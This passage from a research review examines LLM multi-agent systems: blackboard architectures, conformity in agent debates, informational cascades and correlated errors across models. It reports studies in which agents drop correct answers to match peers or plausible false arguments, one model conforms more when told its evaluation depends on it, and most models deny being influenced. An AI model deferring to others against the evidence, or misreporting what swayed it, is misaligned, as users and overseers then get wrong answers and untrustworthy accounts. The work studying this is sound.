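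PatchBoard restores the step in which a change to the board triggers a particular contributor. It doesn't restore the ranking of contributors, since the program takes waiting agents from a queue without estimating which would contribute most.

To test the checks, Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler boards:

| Inserted fault | Plain board | Structured board | PatchBoard |
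| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid format accepted | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or data type accepted | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised edit accepted | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim accepted | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The program stopped nearly all loops because it compares recent states of the board and can halt the work when one repeats. An agent that reworded an old answer might still escape detection, because the new wording would create a new state. False claims were much harder to stop, since a false statement can have the right format and come from an agent with permission to write it.

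PatchBoard completed 84.6 percent of 630 runs in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a table. Flock, another blackboard system, completed 61.6 percent, and a system built with the LangGraph framework completed 30.8 percent. When Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the board each agent could see, the smallest amount worked best. LbMAS, in contrast, shows every agent the whole public board.

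The advantage did not extend to factual questions. On 240 questions from HotpotQA, which require evidence from several documents, the three systems had similar accuracy, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. In the ALFWorld simulation, a failed action exposes a mistaken belief, but on HotpotQA a false claim could pass all of PatchBoard's checks and reach the final answer.

### Choosing who acts next

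The company system that Hunt and colleagues describe also restores triggering, but with a language model. An agent can state in ordinary language what it is waiting for, and a controller called the Board Keeper wakes it when that happens. This is more flexible than Hearsay-II's fixed conditions, but the trigger depends on how a model interprets the board. Mao and colleagues instead removed the central scheduler, and their coding agents take tasks from a queue whenever they are free.

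Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, tested a shared record and a controller separately. Their agents planned trips under constraints such as a budget or a need for vegetarian food. Specialists looked up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and the system automatically copied their search results into a notebook. Only the agents that assembled the plan could read the notebook, while the specialists could see one another's conversation but not search results.

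With GPT-4o and a fixed order of speakers, adding the notebook raised the share of plans that met every constraint from 1.25 to 5 percent. That is probably a change from one plan to four, since the percentages fit a test of 80 tasks. The share of individual user requirements met rose more clearly, from 12.9 to 39.8 percent. The notebook holds the search results themselves, so the planner can use the exact flight number or hotel name even if the agents garble it in conversation.

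Ou and colleagues then replaced the fixed order with an orchestrator, a model that chose the next speaker and could pick an earlier one again. The share of fully correct plans rose from 5 to 6.25 percent with GPT-4o and from 15 to 25 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. With 80 tasks, even the larger gain, from 12 plans to 20, is within sampling error.

The orchestrator returned to the transport and hotel specialists, which had caused the most failures under the fixed order, about 0.65 times each per task. It almost never returned to the other two. Failures on hotel constraints fell from 24.5 to 11.0 percent and on transport from 18.2 to 13.2 percent, while failures on restaurant constraints rose from 3.9 to 6.3 percent. Hearsay-II's implicit goal also directed work toward weak points, but it relied on calculated values. The orchestrator had no ratings and could not read the notebook, so it had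 to infer the weak points from the conversation.

The return visits also used up time, and some conversations reached the step limit before the agents had produced a plan. As a result, the share of tasks with a delivered plan fell from 96.25 percent for both models under the fixed order to 83.75 percent for GPT-4o and 87.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 with the orchestrator.

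## How LLM agents change their answers to match one another

Debate experiments can show whether agents gave up right answers in order to agree, which Han and Zhang's agreement rates for LbMAS could not. Changes from wrong to right also matter, because the agents' average accuracy falls only if changes from right to wrong outnumber them.

### Debates between live agents

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents debate questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics) for two rounds. The agents ran GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, in ten combinations. After debate, the agents' majority vote was less accurate than a vote on their first answers in 21 of the 30 pairings of group and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The largest drop was 12 percentage points, from 40 to 28 percent, for one Llama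 and two Mistral agents on MMLU. The largest gain, 5.6 points, was also on MMLU, for a group with one agent of each model. Many of the other differences are within sampling error.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, although they show this only in charts, without percentages. Agents gave up right answers most often when nobody else in the group shared them, and they resisted less in the second round than in the first. Some of the imbalance may arise because a group that starts out mostly correct has few wrong answers to fix. Three GPT-4o-mini agents, for example, started out 94 percent correct on GSM8K.

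Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their main measure, the "disagreement collapse rate", is how often a debate ended without all the agents giving the right answer, when they had disagreed at first and at least one had been right. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was 86 percent for two Llama agents and 49 percent for three. Both figures include debates in which the agents still disagreed at the end, so they don't measure how often groups went from right to wrong.

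*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for both directions. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The analysis covered 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed. Each copy answered these again in three parallel runs, each starting from its first answer. In one run it reconsidered alone, in another it read the other copies' answers, and in the last it read their answers and reasoning.

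The agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47 percent after reading the other agents' answers, and 51 percent after reading their reasoning too. More than half of the answers that changed in the answers-only run had also changed when the agents reconsidered alone. Without that control, researchers would have attributed every change in the answers-only run to the other agents' influence.

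Hao and colleagues therefore count a case as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and then switched to a peer's. That happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29 percent. The table groups the changes by what was needed to produce them.

| What made the agent change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
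| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning, after it had resisted their answers | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Among agents that kept their answers when alone, reading their peers' answers changed 20 percent of right answers to wrong ones and 19 percent of wrong answers to right ones (percentages calculated from the published counts). But about half of the wrong agents had no peer with the right answer. When Hao and colleagues compared agents with similar numbers of peers on their side, wrong agents adopted an available right answer 33 percent of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one 24 percent of the time.

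The group's vote was no more accurate after the agents read one another's reasoning than after they reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, it was 77.35 percent accurate in both cases, up from 76.2 percent for a vote on their first answers. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57 percent more tokens.

This seems to conflict with Wynn and colleagues, who found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The samples explain part of the difference. Hao and colleagues followed only questions on which the agents disagreed, and just 37 percent of first answers to those questions were right, which left many wrong answers to correct. Wynn and colleagues also mixed strong models with much weaker ones and let them continue for a second round.

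### Scripted majorities

Other experimenters replace the peer agents with scripted responses to control exactly what the tested model reads. They borrow the design from Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people judge the length of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) presents BenchForm, a test with 3,299 reasoning questions. A model first answers the questions on its own. In a separate run, it answers after six scripted agents that all answer incorrectly or all answer correctly.

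| Model | Right to wrong, after six wrong peers | Wrong to right, after six right peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

In tests by Weng and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 24.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. The smallest model in the table followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right, while the larger ones followed right answers about two to three times as readily as wrong ones. The tests had no control in which the model just answered a second time, so these rates include some changes that would have happened anyway.

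Peers misled models more when they had been right in earlier rounds. When these peers were wrong, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 37.9 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Weng and colleagues also tested peers who had been wrong before and were now right. Llama 3 70B then gave wrong answers to 70 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, apparently because a group it had reason to distrust now agreed with it. Weng and colleagues report this as a conformity rate, although the model was moving away from the group's answer.

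Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity when models faced seven peers scripted to give a wrong answer. Across nine tasks, twelve open-weight models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of cases on average. Telling them to reason before answering cut this to 6.7 percent.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested whether current models still change their answers to match others. In October 2026, they tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They first had each model fill in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to find out which words it preferred. The model then chose among four words, either alone or after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the same less-favoured word.

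All six models moved toward the group's answer. With ten participants, the average shift was 49 percentage points when the group chose a word that the model sometimes used, and 30 points when the group chose a near-synonym of the model's favourite word that had never appeared in the model's own answers. The average shift was zero when the group's word largely changed the meaning of the sentence. For words that the models sometimes used, Claude Opus 5.5 moved least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved most, by 73.

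Models of late 2026 therefore still follow a unanimous group. But the participants in this test were invented, and several of the words would have been acceptable answers, so the test can't measure how often debate turns right answers wrong. Hao and colleagues repeated their live experiment on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its MMLU-Pro answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent, so it is risky to apply one model's rate to another. In all eight combinations of model and test they tried, peer influence corrected at least as many answers as it made wrong, though only the main GPT-4o result could be distinguished from sampling error.

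### Why debate might not improve beliefs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect corrections and new errors to balance. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way, since wins and losses average out to zero.

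In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and this is also the probability that the agent will give it. After each round, the agent reads a set of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it. If a is the weight of the right answer, b the combined weight of the wrong ones, n the number of answers read and c the number of those that are right, then

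new belief = (a + c) / (a + b + n)

In an invented example, five identical agents all read one another, with a = 3 and b = 2, so each believes in the right answer with probability 0.6. If four of the five answer correctly, the new belief is (3 + 4) / 10, or 0.7. If only one does, it falls to 0.4. On average, three answer correctly, which keeps the belief at (3 + 3) / 10, or 0.6.

A single debate can go well or badly. An early majority shifts every agent's belief towards its answer, making that answer more likely in the next round, much as a false peak attracted further work in Hearsay-II. But nothing in the model except the agents' initial beliefs favours right majorities over wrong ones, so the average result across debates doesn't change.

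The proof depends on four assumptions:

- Agents treat answers as votes, and the reasoning behind an answer has no effect.
- Every vote carries the same weight, whether it is right or wrong.
- An agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if identical agents all read one another.
- All agents answer at the same time, using the previous round's answers.

Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when each agent stays as accurate as before. Five independent agents that are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 68 percent of the time. If discussion brought them all to one shared answer that was right 60 percent of the time, the vote's accuracy would fall by 8 percentage points.

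The experiments by Choi and colleagues are consistent with this. Five Qwen2.5 7B agents averaged 76.9 percent over seven tests when they voted on their first answers, and 73.8 percent when they used the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. Three GPT-4 agents scored about the same with voting and debate on four tests.

They also tracked the agents' average accuracy from round to round and describe it as essentially flat. On most tests it was, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the fifth. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent averaged 81 percent, whereas the five agents averaged 54 percent in round 1 of the debate. If round 1 means the first answers after an exchange, the largest change was a drop in accuracy before the flat stretch began.

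#### What breaks the balance

Changing who reads whom can break the third assumption. Choi and colleagues show this with three agents in a line, where the two at the ends read only the middle one, and with four in a ring. In both cases the agents' beliefs drift apart, so an agent's belief no longer matches the average of those it reads. Using different models in a group can also break the assumption, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if the agents all read one another and start with equally heavy weights.

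Any departure from equal votes is more useful to a designer, because it lets debate shift beliefs in a particular direction. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if agents weight answers by a confidence score, and the score tends to be higher for right answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion to the model and proves a similar upward drift, provided that training has made those critiques favour the truth. By the same logic, debate would make beliefs less accurate if wrong answers came with more confidence or more persuasive arguments.

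Choi and colleagues measured how much debate would improve if agents never abandoned a right answer. They checked each agent's answers against the correct ones and froze the agent as soon as it was right, so its peers could correct it but never mislead it. After five rounds, the Qwen agents averaged 82.9 percent, against 70.8 percent for ordinary debate. A real system has no correct answers to check against. When the agents used the majority answer instead, the average reached about 76 percent, no better than voting once at the start.

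### Three causes that look alike

An agent may switch to the majority's answer because it is unsure, because training has made it agreeable, or because another agent's argument persuaded it.

Guo and colleagues relate deference and agreeableness to a distinction the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955 between informational influence, which works on people who want to be right, and normative influence, which works on people who want to avoid conflict. In an ordinary debate, each agent sees the other agents' answers, the number of agents behind each answer, and the arguments all at once. To identify which of these causes an agent to change its answer, an experiment must vary one and hold the others fixed.

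#### Isolating persuasion

In runs by Hao and colleagues, there were 487 cases where an agent kept its answer when alone and again after seeing its peers' answers, but switched after reading their reasoning. The agent went from a right answer to a wrong one in 166 of these cases, from wrong to right in 146, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

Hao and colleagues then had a single scripted peer defend a wrong answer on questions where GPT-4o had already proved easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 percent of the time when the peer gave no argument and 87 percent of the time when the peer added a plausible false one. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Text that resembled reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem led GPT-4o to adopt the wrong answer 78 percent of the time, but it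 made DeepSeek less likely to switch. Part of the effect on GPT-4o may therefore come from the look or length of an argument. The choice of questions made the rates themselves high, so only the differences between them are informative.

#### Isolating social pressure

An agent that changes its answer after seeing only other agents' answers, without their reasoning, could be deferring to their judgment or just being agreeable. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations by using a choice with no right answer, whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave each model a preference for one fruit and told it that other members of the group preferred the alternative.

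Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot carried their names than when it was anonymous. The opinions were the same in both conditions, so the difference can't come from information about the fruit. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Bito and colleagues also tested deference by telling the models that the others had seen the room's walls and lighting, and five models then followed more often. Most of the models therefore conformed for both reasons.

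Soffer and colleagues found a social effect on questions that have right answers. They assigned the tested model to "Group Blue" and labelled its peers, which gave wrong answers, either Blue or Green. The models adopted the wrong answer in 16.4 percent of cases when the peers were Blue and 4.2 percent when they were Green, although a peer's colour is no evidence of whether its answer is right. When the models reasoned first, the rates were 8.0 percent with Blue peers and 4.8 percent with Green peers.

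#### Isolating doubt and repetition

Differences in how sure a model is also provide evidence for deference. Guo and colleagues found that models switched more often on questions where their own answers had varied. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found the largest shifts toward words the model already wrote some of the time.

LLMs can also abandon correct answers when no other speaker is present. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) answer a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines repeated "The answer is B" and named no speaker, the models dropped 66.5 percent of their right answers. The rate was 57.4 percent when each line began with a label such as "Person 1", and 79.4 percent when the lines came from a panel of experts. When simply asked to double-check, the models dropped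 only 10.3 percent. Much of what has been attributed to peer pressure in other experiments may therefore be a response to repeated text. The models given unsigned lines could not have been deferring to a visible majority, but they could still have taken the text itself as evidence.

#### Tests that leave the cause open

Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would score points only for correct answers, but this did not noticeably reduce the loss of right answers. Perhaps agreeableness was not the main cause, or perhaps a sentence in a prompt can't override it.

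Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how often agents gave up right answers and how sycophantic they were. But GPT-5-mini assigned the sycophancy scores after reading the debates, and it was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, so part of the correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored. In a more informative test, they used prompts to make each agent anything from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker". Accuracy in debates between two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA stayed between 82.0 and 83.9 percent, with two peacemakers scoring lowest.

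Agents do not reliably admit that a group has influenced them. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which they had changed their answers under the group's influence. Llama 3 70B admitted the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

### When discussion helps

Discussion is most justified when no agent has all the facts, as in the evacuation task set by Li, Naito and Shirado, because voting cannot combine facts that different agents hold. The groups in that task did badly because their members shared too little of what they knew, not because they discussed the problem.

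When all the agents have the same information, exchange can help if someone has the right answer and the others can recognise it. Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agents scored 5.6 percent when no peers were right, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. A single correct peer helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came when wrong answers were no longer in the majority, so the procedure did poorly at its purpose of letting a good argument prevail over a popular mistake.

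In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, groups of different models sometimes did better after debating. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents went from 88.4 to 92.8 percent on GSM8K, and the group with one agent of each model gained on both GSM8K and MMLU. This is probably because a weaker model can follow a worked solution it could not have produced. No group gained on CommonsenseQA, where there is less to check step by step.

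Yao and colleagues report larger gains on MMLU-Pro, where three Qwen agents scored 72.1 percent after debate, up from 66.5 percent for one agent. Two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0 percent, or 74.2 percent when a separate judge picked the winner. They don't report the score for a simple vote among three agents, so the gain may come more from having three answers than from discussing them.

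Some earlier evidence that debate outperforms voting may also reflect how researchers extracted the final answers. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with an older extraction method, debate got 75 percent and voting got 67 percent. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, which reduced extraction errors, voting got 94 percent and debate got 89 percent.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also presents a theoretical case for debate. It compares the martingale result of Choi and colleagues with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, who model debate as inference about a hidden concept. In their model, if some response in a round fits the correct concept well, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without that response, and under further conditions debate can beat the initial vote. The two results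 are compatible because Choi and colleagues assume that a good response has no more influence than a bad one, whereas Hu and colleagues let a response's content affect its influence. Which model is more accurate depends on how well the agents can judge arguments, which varies by task.

Making agents stubborn would also forfeit the benefits of changing answers. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to switch and told the top fifth to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. Their method could predict whether an agent would switch, but not whether the switch would be a mistake.

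### From debate transcripts to a shared draft

Agents that edit one shared document may not see separate answers to count. The effects of majority size and group labels are then much less relevant, unless the board shows who wrote what. The martingale argument does not apply either, because it assumes that all agents answer at once and that every answer remains a separate vote. Choi and colleagues leave open what happens when agents take turns, and in a shared draft each agent can also overwrite the previous agent's text.

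The effect of unsigned text probably carries over best to blackboards. When Hu and Qu put the wrong answer in what looked like a corrupted log, the models abandoned 68 percent of their correct answers. When it looked like a retrieved reference, they abandoned 80 percent. An entry on a blackboard is more like these than like another agent's vote. Zhou's chart-reading model likewise followed its own mistaken note over the image. However, Hu and Qu used small models and multiple-choice questions, and a false claim in a draft may appear once rather than six times, as in their test.

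BenchForm is closer to a shared board than a debate is, in that the tested model reads the others' answers before giving its own. An agent that acts late in an LbMAS round does the same. The size of the effect may differ on a shared board, however, because a draft rarely contains six identical answers from six agents.

A draft also changes gradually. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that the models they tested refused to follow a group to a word with a very different meaning but accepted one with a similar meaning. They suggest that a group could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, but successive edits to a draft would provide such steps.

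The right-to-wrong rates from debate experiments can't be applied to blackboard systems. An agent that starts from a wrong draft on the board has given no earlier answer, so the debate measure would record no change. To detect the loss of a right answer, researchers would need to collect a private answer from each agent before and after it reads the board, and have a second copy of the agent reconsider without the board.

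## How much agreement proves when agents read the same board

Agents can settle on the same wrong answer even if none of them is trying to please the others. Each agent in a sequence may reasonably consider earlier agents' choices, until no agent's own evidence affects what it chooses. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade.

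### How a cascade starts

Their model describes people deciding in turn whether to adopt a behaviour, but it applies equally well to agents choosing in turn between two answers, A and B, that start out equally likely. Each agent has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer with probability p, and sees all the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Agents gain nothing by agreeing, so each picks the answer that is more probable given what it has seen, or tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

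Suppose that p is 0.7 and the right answer is A.

1. The first agent has only its own evidence, so it chooses A 70 percent of the time.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's evidence from its choice. If its own evidence points the same way, it makes the same choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents chose differently, the third is in the same position as the first. If both chose B, the third chooses B too, even when its own evidence points to A. From what it knows, B still has a 57 percent chance of being right.
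4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen B in any case, so the third choice tells it nothing new. It also chooses B, and so does every agent after it.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one answer is two choices ahead, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) puts it. After two agents, there is a 59.5 percent chance of a cascade on the right answer and a 19.5 percent chance of one on the wrong answer. In the remaining 21 percent of cases the agents have disagreed, and the next pair starts afresh with the same odds. In the long run,

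share of cascades that are wrong = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2 × (1 − p + p²))

If each agent alone is right with probability p = 0.7, a line of a thousand agents, each reading the choices before it, is wrong 24.7 percent of the time. That is better than one agent alone, which is wrong 30 percent of the time, but worse than a majority vote of three independent agents, which is wrong 21.6 percent of the time. With five independent agents, the majority is wrong 16.3 percent of the time.

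The comparison depends on how agents break ties. If they followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, a second matching choice would always reflect a second piece of matching evidence. Only 15.5 percent of cascades would then be wrong, which is about the error rate of a majority of five.

What agreement proves also depends on whether agents can see each other's evidence or only their conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their original model, in which people see only earlier choices, with one in which they also see the evidence behind those choices. In the second model, a person may still go along with the majority, but later people can see that person's contrary evidence, and enough such evidence eventually changes the group's choice. On a blackboard, an entry that gives only a conclusion is like a choice in the original model, while an entry that reports a measurement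 or a source adds evidence that later agents can use.

Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand matching choices may rest on the evidence of the first two agents. In the example, a single contrary fact visible to everyone and as reliable as one agent's private evidence would make the next agent's choice depend on its own evidence again.

### Cascades among language models

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that LLM agents would herd in the same way if they acted in turn and combined evidence by Bayes' theorem. Real models only approximate Bayesian updating. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, weighed a private clue against the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompts stated how reliable the clue and each adviser were. A weight of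 1 is correct, and a lower weight means the model underused the information.

| Task | Reliability of each clue or adviser | Weight on own clue | Weight on AI advisers | Followed own clue in a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.56 | 40% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The tie results are close enough to a coin toss that the original model is a reasonable guide. If agents followed their own clue in 61 percent of ties and otherwise behaved as the model assumes, 23 percent of cascades would be wrong.

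In the legal task, where the information was weakest, the models gave an adviser's decision almost twice the weight of their own clue. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* suggests that uncertainty triggers something like social conformity. The evidence is weak because the task's subject changed along with the reliability of the clues. The errors were also small. When the correct probability was 65 percent, the models' average stated confidence was 68 percent.

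These advisers were scripted, whereas *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) let the agents create the social signal themselves. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any it liked. In some runs it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For each of 13 models, the experiment had one run of 1,440 agents without counts, eight runs of 720 agents with counts, and eight more in which the songs were also sorted by count.

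Early choices had a lasting effect. When the songs were sorted by count, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the run without counts did. This was true of all 13 models, and of 12 of them when the counts appeared in random order. The experiment copied Music Lab, a study of people in which early choices were the better predictor only when the songs were sorted. Later choices in the human study also moved back towards the songs people preferred when choosing independently. Hashemi and colleagues found LLM groups less able to correct themselves in this way.

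More capable models herded less. Models without built-in reasoning departed from their independent recommendations two to three times as far as reasoning models did, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were sorted. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to the songs, while the models only read the lyrics. Musical taste has no right answer, so the experiment measured departures from independent judgement rather than mistakes.

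The design does resemble a blackboard with a scheduler in one way, since an agent could read only four of the 48 songs. A good song with a low count could stay unpopular because no agent read it. In Hearsay-II, a false peak suppressed competing hypotheses in a similar way.

### What unanimity is worth

Suppose five agents choose between two answers and each is right 70 percent of the time. If they answer independently, all five are right 16.8 percent of the time (0.7⁵) and all five are wrong 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵). They rarely all agree, but when they do, they are right 98.6 percent of the time.

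Now suppose that in some share c of cases, all five copy a single answer that is itself right 70 percent of the time. Then

R = c × 0.7 + (1 − c) × 0.7⁵

W = c × 0.3 + (1 − c) × 0.3⁵

chance that a unanimous answer is right = R / (R + W)

R is the chance that all five give the right answer, and W the chance that all five give the wrong one.

| How the agents answer | Unanimous | Right when unanimous |
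| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 17.1% | 98.6% |
| All copy one answer in a tenth of cases | 25.3% | 87.3% |
| All copy one answer in half of cases | 58.5% | 74.2% |
| All copy one answer every time | 100% | 70.0% |
| In turn, as in the cascade model | 79.0% | 75.3% |

Even occasional copying makes agreement much weaker evidence, because copying always produces agreement, which is rare among independent answers. When the agents copy in 10 percent of cases, those cases account for 39 percent of the unanimous answers and 93 percent of the unanimous wrong answers.

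Adding agents can make unanimous agreement less reliable. Ten independent agents that agree are almost certainly right. But if all ten copy the same answer in a tenth of cases, a unanimous answer is right only 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for five agents. Ten independent agents agree so rarely that most unanimous answers come from copying.

Copying here means anything that gives the agents the same answer for the same reason, such as a false note on the board or a misconception from training. Frequent unanimity can therefore be a sign of dependence. LbMAS had at least six agents, and they agreed unanimously on 52.5 percent of the GPQA science questions, although the group's vote was right on only 54 percent. Six independent agents, each with a 54 percent chance of being right on every question, would all be right about 2.5 percent of the time. The LbMAS agents' answers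 were clearly not independent in this sense, though perhaps partly because some questions were easy for all of them.

In *Determining Confidence When Integrating Contributions from Multiple Agents*, Becker and Corkill (2007) discuss the same problem for blackboard and multi-agent systems. They imagine three observers who each report a coin toss correctly 80 percent of the time, and who all report heads. If their errors are independent, heads is 98.5 percent likely. If they always make the same errors, heads is 80 percent likely, however many observers there are. They argue that a system that doesn't know how far the errors overlap should report the whole range from 80 to 98.5 percent.

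In simulations of larger groups, some agents built on others' results. Even when the dependence between agents was 25 percent, a system that assumed they were independent misjudged its confidence by about 10 percent on average. The assumption did little harm when every agent was nearly perfect, because there were few errors to share.

### Why Hearsay-II could count mutual support

Hearsay-II also treated agreement as evidence, raising the credibility of hypotheses in what Erman and colleagues call "mutually supportive clusters". It had better reason to do so than a group of similar LLM agents, because its knowledge sources drew on different kinds of knowledge, which tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a mumbled word might sound like "Reddy", but mumbling doesn't affect which words the grammar allows next.

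To use invented numbers, suppose a wrong word has a one in ten chance of passing each of two checks, one against the sound and one against the grammar. If the checks are independent, it passes both one time in a hundred. If the second check repeats the first, the word still passes both one time in ten, so the second approval adds no evidence.

Hearsay-II's checks were only partly independent. A program called SEG divided the recording into short segments and labelled their sounds. The programs that proposed words from the recording used these labels, and so did VERIFY, which checked words that the grammar had predicted. If SEG mislabelled a sound, the mistake could cause errors in both the word proposals and VERIFY's checks. WORD-SEQ and PARSE, which built and checked word sequences, relied on grammar. The grammar included much of the system's knowledge of meaning, because it used categories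 such as "Author" and "Topic" instead of "noun". A phrase that satisfied the grammar had already met most of the system's requirements for making sense, so its meaning provided little separate evidence.

Even different kinds of knowledge could support the same mistake, as sound and grammar both did for "are Reddy" in the Feigenbaum run.

When a critic on an LLM blackboard approves the work of a planner that runs the same model, its approval may be closer to a repeated check than a new one, even though the roles can look as varied as Hearsay-II's programs.

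### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models can make answers more independent, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

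Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly, and whether one is wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is. Both are right on 49 percent of questions and both are wrong on 9 percent. If they choose among the wrong options at random, they are right in 94 percent of the cases where they agree. If they pick the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, that drops to 90 percent. If they also fail on exactly the same questions, it drops to 80 percent.

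Using models from different companies reduces shared errors a little. Kim and colleagues found that, with other measured features held fixed, two models from the same company matched on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. In the larger group of models, a shared architecture added another 8 points. But more accurate models shared more errors even when their companies and architectures differed, so a team of the best available models may be less diverse than it looks.

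Shared errors also make a model less reliable as a judge of other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A decider on a blackboard could likewise accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

Sometimes nearly every model chooses the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Random choice would have put about 23 percent of the models on the most popular wrong option. These models are now old, but a newer test suggests the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the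 same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, since a designer may not know beforehand which model will do best. Still, it shows a problem that better voting alone may not solve. If most models share a misconception, a designer can't tell a correct minority from a mistaken one by counting votes.

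### When no agent has all the facts

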